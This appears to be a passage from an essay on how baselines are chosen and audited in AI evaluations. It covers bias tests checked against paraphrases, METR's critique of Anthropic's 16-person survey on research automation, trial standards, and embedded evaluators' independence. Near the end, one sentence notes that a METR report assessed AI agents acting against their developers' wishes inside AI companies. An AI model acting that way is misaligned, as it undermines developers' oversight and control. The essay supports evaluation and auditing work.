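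Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 steering strengths for each feature but only one prompt for each label. Prompting still performed better, so the uneven tuning doesn't undermine that result, though it would have undermined a narrow win for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, which would have put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

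A comparison at equal compute should count the compute used to prepare each method. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers can reuse it for thousands of concepts. A probe takes little compute to train but needs labelled examples of each concept. In AxBench, an AI model wrote those examples for less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. Researchers who already know which concepts they want therefore save very little money by avoiding labels.

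### Comparing with a harmless change

Even a fair comparison of methods can mislead if the measurement captures something other than the intended effect. To test a model for gender bias, researchers often swap the gender words in a prompt and count how often the answer changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that models also change their answers when someone merely rewords the prompt.

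In a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical cases, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the paraphrasing result, a researcher might conclude that the model was biased in about one case in seven.

The paraphrase should change about as much text as the gender swap does. On one medical question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%. A baseline with much heavier editing than the gender swap could therefore hide a real bias, and a baseline with much lighter editing could make bias appear where there is none.

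Yang and colleagues then rechecked MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style affected models' medical decisions. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five statistical measures. Only five results remained significant when compared with matched paraphrases and corrected for the number of tests. All five involved adding colourful language to prompts for the smaller model, and none involved gender.

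Yang and colleagues would have found much more apparent bias with a less demanding baseline. When they compared the edits only with the random variation in a model's answers to an unchanged prompt, the edits appeared to have an effect in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Only two of those 14 effects remained when they compared the edits with paraphrases instead.

The paraphrase test can still detect real effects. Yang and colleagues gave models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female cut the odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" by about 40%. The model was usually so confident that its answer rarely changed, and gender swaps changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. A researcher who counted only changed answers might have dismissed the bias as negligible.

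The tests on MedPerturb could still have missed a gender effect, because the dataset has only 100 cases and some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning.

The test also casts doubt on DiscrimEval, which had a suitably low correlation with capability in Ren and colleagues' study. When Yang and colleagues ran DiscrimEval on two Llama models, none of its 14 demographic comparisons was significant when compared against paraphrases, so its low correlation could partly reflect noise.

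The same check applies to claims that training has reduced bias. If gender swaps change 15% of a model's answers before training and 5% afterwards, while paraphrases change 14% and 4%, the training has mainly made the model less sensitive to wording rather than less biased. That is useful, but a larger model might have brought the same improvement, since Yang and colleagues found that larger models were generally less sensitive to such changes.

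## How the choice of baseline is audited

Neither the person making a claim nor an auditor can observe the counterfactual outcome, but the auditor can check how the claimant estimated it and whether the same method gives correct answers in cases where there was no intervention. In 2026, METR did some of this checking on Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research.

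### What an auditor can check

An auditor can most easily check whether the claimant named the baseline and fixed it before seeing the results. This check requires a dated record, such as a trial registration, with enough detail that two people would calculate the same number from it. "The expected rate of progress" isn't specific enough unless the record also includes the rate and the data behind it. Forecasts collected before a trial also help, because nobody can later revise what people expected of the control group.

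The auditor should also ask who chose the baseline and what they would have gained from the alternatives. An interested party can still choose well, but the auditor can use that interest to decide which alternatives to check. She should look for defensible lower baselines when a forest developer made the choice, and for defensible baselines that include less existing risk when an AI company is defending a release.

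The auditor can also run a placebo test on an earlier period. In the invented council office, the number of claims each caseworker closed a month rose by five a year, from 40 in the first year to 60 in the fifth, and the AI drafting tool arrived in the sixth. She can test each baseline as if the tool had arrived in the fifth year. The average of the first four years is 47.5 claims, so using it as the baseline shows a gain of 12.5 claims before the tool was in use. The trend over those four years predicts 60 and correctly shows no gain. She can therefore reject the average even though she doesn't know what would have happened in the sixth year without the tool.

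She can do the same with other offices, as forest researchers did with areas that had no project. If 19 other offices never received the tool, the office that did would still rank first among the 20 about one time in 20, even if the tool were useless. With only a handful of offices, chance would put it first more often, so ranking first would be weak evidence that the tool works.

A baseline can pass these tests and still be wrong for the year being measured, for instance if a new law halved the paperwork in the month the tool was introduced. A claimant can also try many baselines and keep one that passes, so the auditor should choose the placebo periods herself.

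She can then recalculate the effect under every baseline a reasonable person might defend, ideally from a list she wrote before doing any calculations. It also helps to work out how far the baseline would have to move to change the conclusion. If the council needs a gain of 10 claims to justify the cost of the tool, and its caseworkers now close 65, the gain is too small under any baseline above 55, including the 60 they closed the year before.

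Results often change under reanalysis even when nobody disputes the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results.

Finally, the claimant should say when the baseline expires. A fixed date is simplest, but a trigger may work better when conditions change unevenly. The council could agree to replace its trend once the same method's predictions are off by more than five claims in offices without the tool. For a biology trial, the trigger could be a change in how search engines work, or a clearly different success rate in the control group when someone repeats the trial.

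### METR's review of a 16-person survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had scored at or near the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. They compared the model with an entry-level researcher, judging whether it was more likely than not to be able to replace one within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

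According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR began its review on 6 March and used Anthropic's published documents, its own tests of Claude models and general impressions of Opus 4.6 from the model's public use. Anthropic also shared the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of progress and summaries of its conversations with survey participants.

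Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But only 11 of the 16 participants initially chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had either forecast an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and, in effect, counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered this a significant issue and gave a more accurate summary, which is that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

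One missing answer hardly affects the finding that most employees were sceptical, but it undermines the claim that nobody disagreed. If some employees had a different threshold in mind, the comparison Anthropic defined in advance was not clear enough for everyone to answer the same question.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too. If each had a 10% chance of changing their answer when asked about it, the chance that at least one would have changed it is about 69%. METR saw only summaries, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, so it rated the follow-up as a minor issue. Anthropic's later check of employees' claims about Mythos Preview was one-sided in the same way.

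METR was more concerned about the survey's answer options. The lowest option was "<50% chance", so sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%. A survey like that can't establish that a risk is very low. METR also doubted that employees could judge the question accurately, since its own trial had found that programmers misjudged whether AI had made them faster.

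The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents' answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter safety level that the survey was meant to help rule in or out. A label above the main question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR treated the wording and the small sample as minor issues.

METR also questioned whether replacing a researcher was the right test. Progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of research, with AI doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results. A larger or better-worded survey would not settle which comparison is right for the risk. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

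In a summary published on 8 May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests, and partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic did not have those months of use to draw on when it published its conclusion in February, so they help support the conclusion but don't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

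METR asked Anthropic to:

- survey more people, and describe what access they had to the model and for how long;
- use neutral wording, and either add an option such as "<1% chance" or let people give any percentage;
- report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on research.

During the review, Anthropic gave METR further details, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes. METR found these useful but still needed outside evidence. It expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and specifying that the improvements in the survey question were "modest", so it wrote a second version of its review without those two criticisms. METR recommends that readers use the original. Both versions include its objections to the survey's design.

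A larger sample would not be enough on its own. Anthropic's March productivity poll had 130 respondents, but they chose whether to take part. Anthropic could learn more by asking the same people about each new model and checking their forecasts three months later. Even a perfect forecasting record would be limited evidence if every correct answer so far had been "no", because it wouldn't show whether employees would notice the first model that could do the job.

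### What the emerging standards require

Researchers have begun to develop standards for comparisons involving AI, but mostly for trials and benchmarks rather than staff surveys like the one Anthropic relied on.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their interview study, describes nine problems that 16 practitioners had met in uplift trials, and nine possible solutions. One problem is a control condition that doesn't represent the relevant counterfactual. Paskov and colleagues class this as a failure of construct validity: the study doesn't measure what the researchers intended, however well they randomised it. Other fields have had this problem too, but they judge the usual remedies inadequate for AI. The proposed solutions include shared conventions for baselines and controls, and saved versions of AI systems.

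The interview study documents problems but does not set rules, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company. The practitioners discussed 16 trials and did not expect three of them to be made public, for commercial or security reasons. An outside auditor may never learn what those three trials used as a control.

The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are more demanding. They require researchers to test how sensitive their results are to their assumptions, and they count analyses not specified in advance as a threat to the result. They also set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers by 19% would not meet that threshold, since its confidence interval implies a P value of roughly 0.03.

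The stricter significance level makes it harder to mistake a lucky choice of analysis for a discovery. But a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. That is a heavy burden in biology, where the Active Site trial was already too small to detect a doubling reliably. A dangerous effect can also be worth acting on before the evidence meets such a strict standard.

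STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk but not randomised trials. Its criteria fall into six areas, including baseline performance. To meet the baseline criteria, developers report who was in the human comparison group and how the group scored, or explain why there was no such group and what they used instead.

Wei and colleagues' checklist covers human baselines, in which people take the same test as a model. Researchers use it to report whom the participants represent, how they were recruited, and what instructions, time and tools the participants had. These details matter in comparisons like the one in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, where novices with AI had more time than the experts.

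A developer can follow a reporting standard and still choose a poor baseline, as long as it describes the baseline accurately. The description is still useful because an auditor can use it to repeat the comparison with a better baseline.

### Auditors who depend on the company they check

METR reviewed the February report under a nondisclosure agreement. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review, as well as the right to redact sensitive information, but it used neither. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous.

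The rules an auditor applies also limit how good an audit can be. Accredited auditors had checked the forest projects' inflated baselines, and Verra eventually began having baselines allocated to developers instead of letting them set their own. AI has no equivalent body, so AI developers still write the thresholds and choose the comparisons that outsiders review.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month, leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided power dynamic and potential conflicts of interest. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a company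 may hesitate to criticise it if the company could withdraw her access.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not need Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly.

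METR's arrangement is more independent. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

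Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, although it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

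The first major test of the new terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

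METR had faced fewer restrictions earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes. That assessment was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside those companies. Acceleration is harder to discuss in public because, to estimate how fast a company would have progressed without AI, an auditor needs to know about its computing power and research advances, which are among the things the company most wants to hide from competitors.

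A trusted auditor can partly replace public evidence, but readers must then trust her judgement as well as her honesty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A second evaluator with the same access could show how much the conclusions depend on who interprets the evidence.

Progress elsewhere has been slower. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the firings, an auditor who relies on staff to explain how a company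 chose its baseline will learn less if they are afraid to talk.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report. A review commissioned by the trust would at least prevent the company's managers from choosing who reviews their work.

### Fixed rules and flexible ones

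A baseline is easiest to audit when a rule fixes it, because the auditor only has to check that the claimant followed the rule. But a fixed baseline becomes less accurate as the world changes, while a flexible one lets the claimant pick a favourable comparison.

Suppose the council office fixes its baseline at 60 claims a month, the level just before the tool arrived, although the number would have kept rising by five a year without the tool. This would overstate the tool's effect by five claims a month in the first year, 10 in the second and 15 in the third. If the council could instead choose the most flattering of three baselines each year, with errors of the size assumed earlier, it would overstate the effect by about 8.5 claims a month on average. The fixed baseline therefore gives a smaller overstatement in the first year and a larger one after that.

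The comparison slightly understates the case for a fixed baseline. Anyone who knows the trend can correct for a fixed baseline's error, but outsiders usually can't correct for selection because they can't tell how many baselines a claimant tried before choosing one. This is a reason to keep a fixed rule somewhat longer than its average error alone would justify, but not indefinitely.

A rule can also allow changes as long as they are disclosed. Hong and colleagues added a pooled analysis to their biology trial but also reported the registered result, so readers can give the added analysis less weight. The ONS published excess deaths under both its old and new methods. An AI company that replaces a threshold could likewise report whether its current model would have crossed the old one. This would take little extra work while the old data and models are still available.

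Thorough audits also take time. METR published its review nine weeks after starting it. By then, Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview, and the review does not apply to that model. Embedded evaluators may be able to work faster because they don't have to request each document separately. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic in October came out on 5 November.
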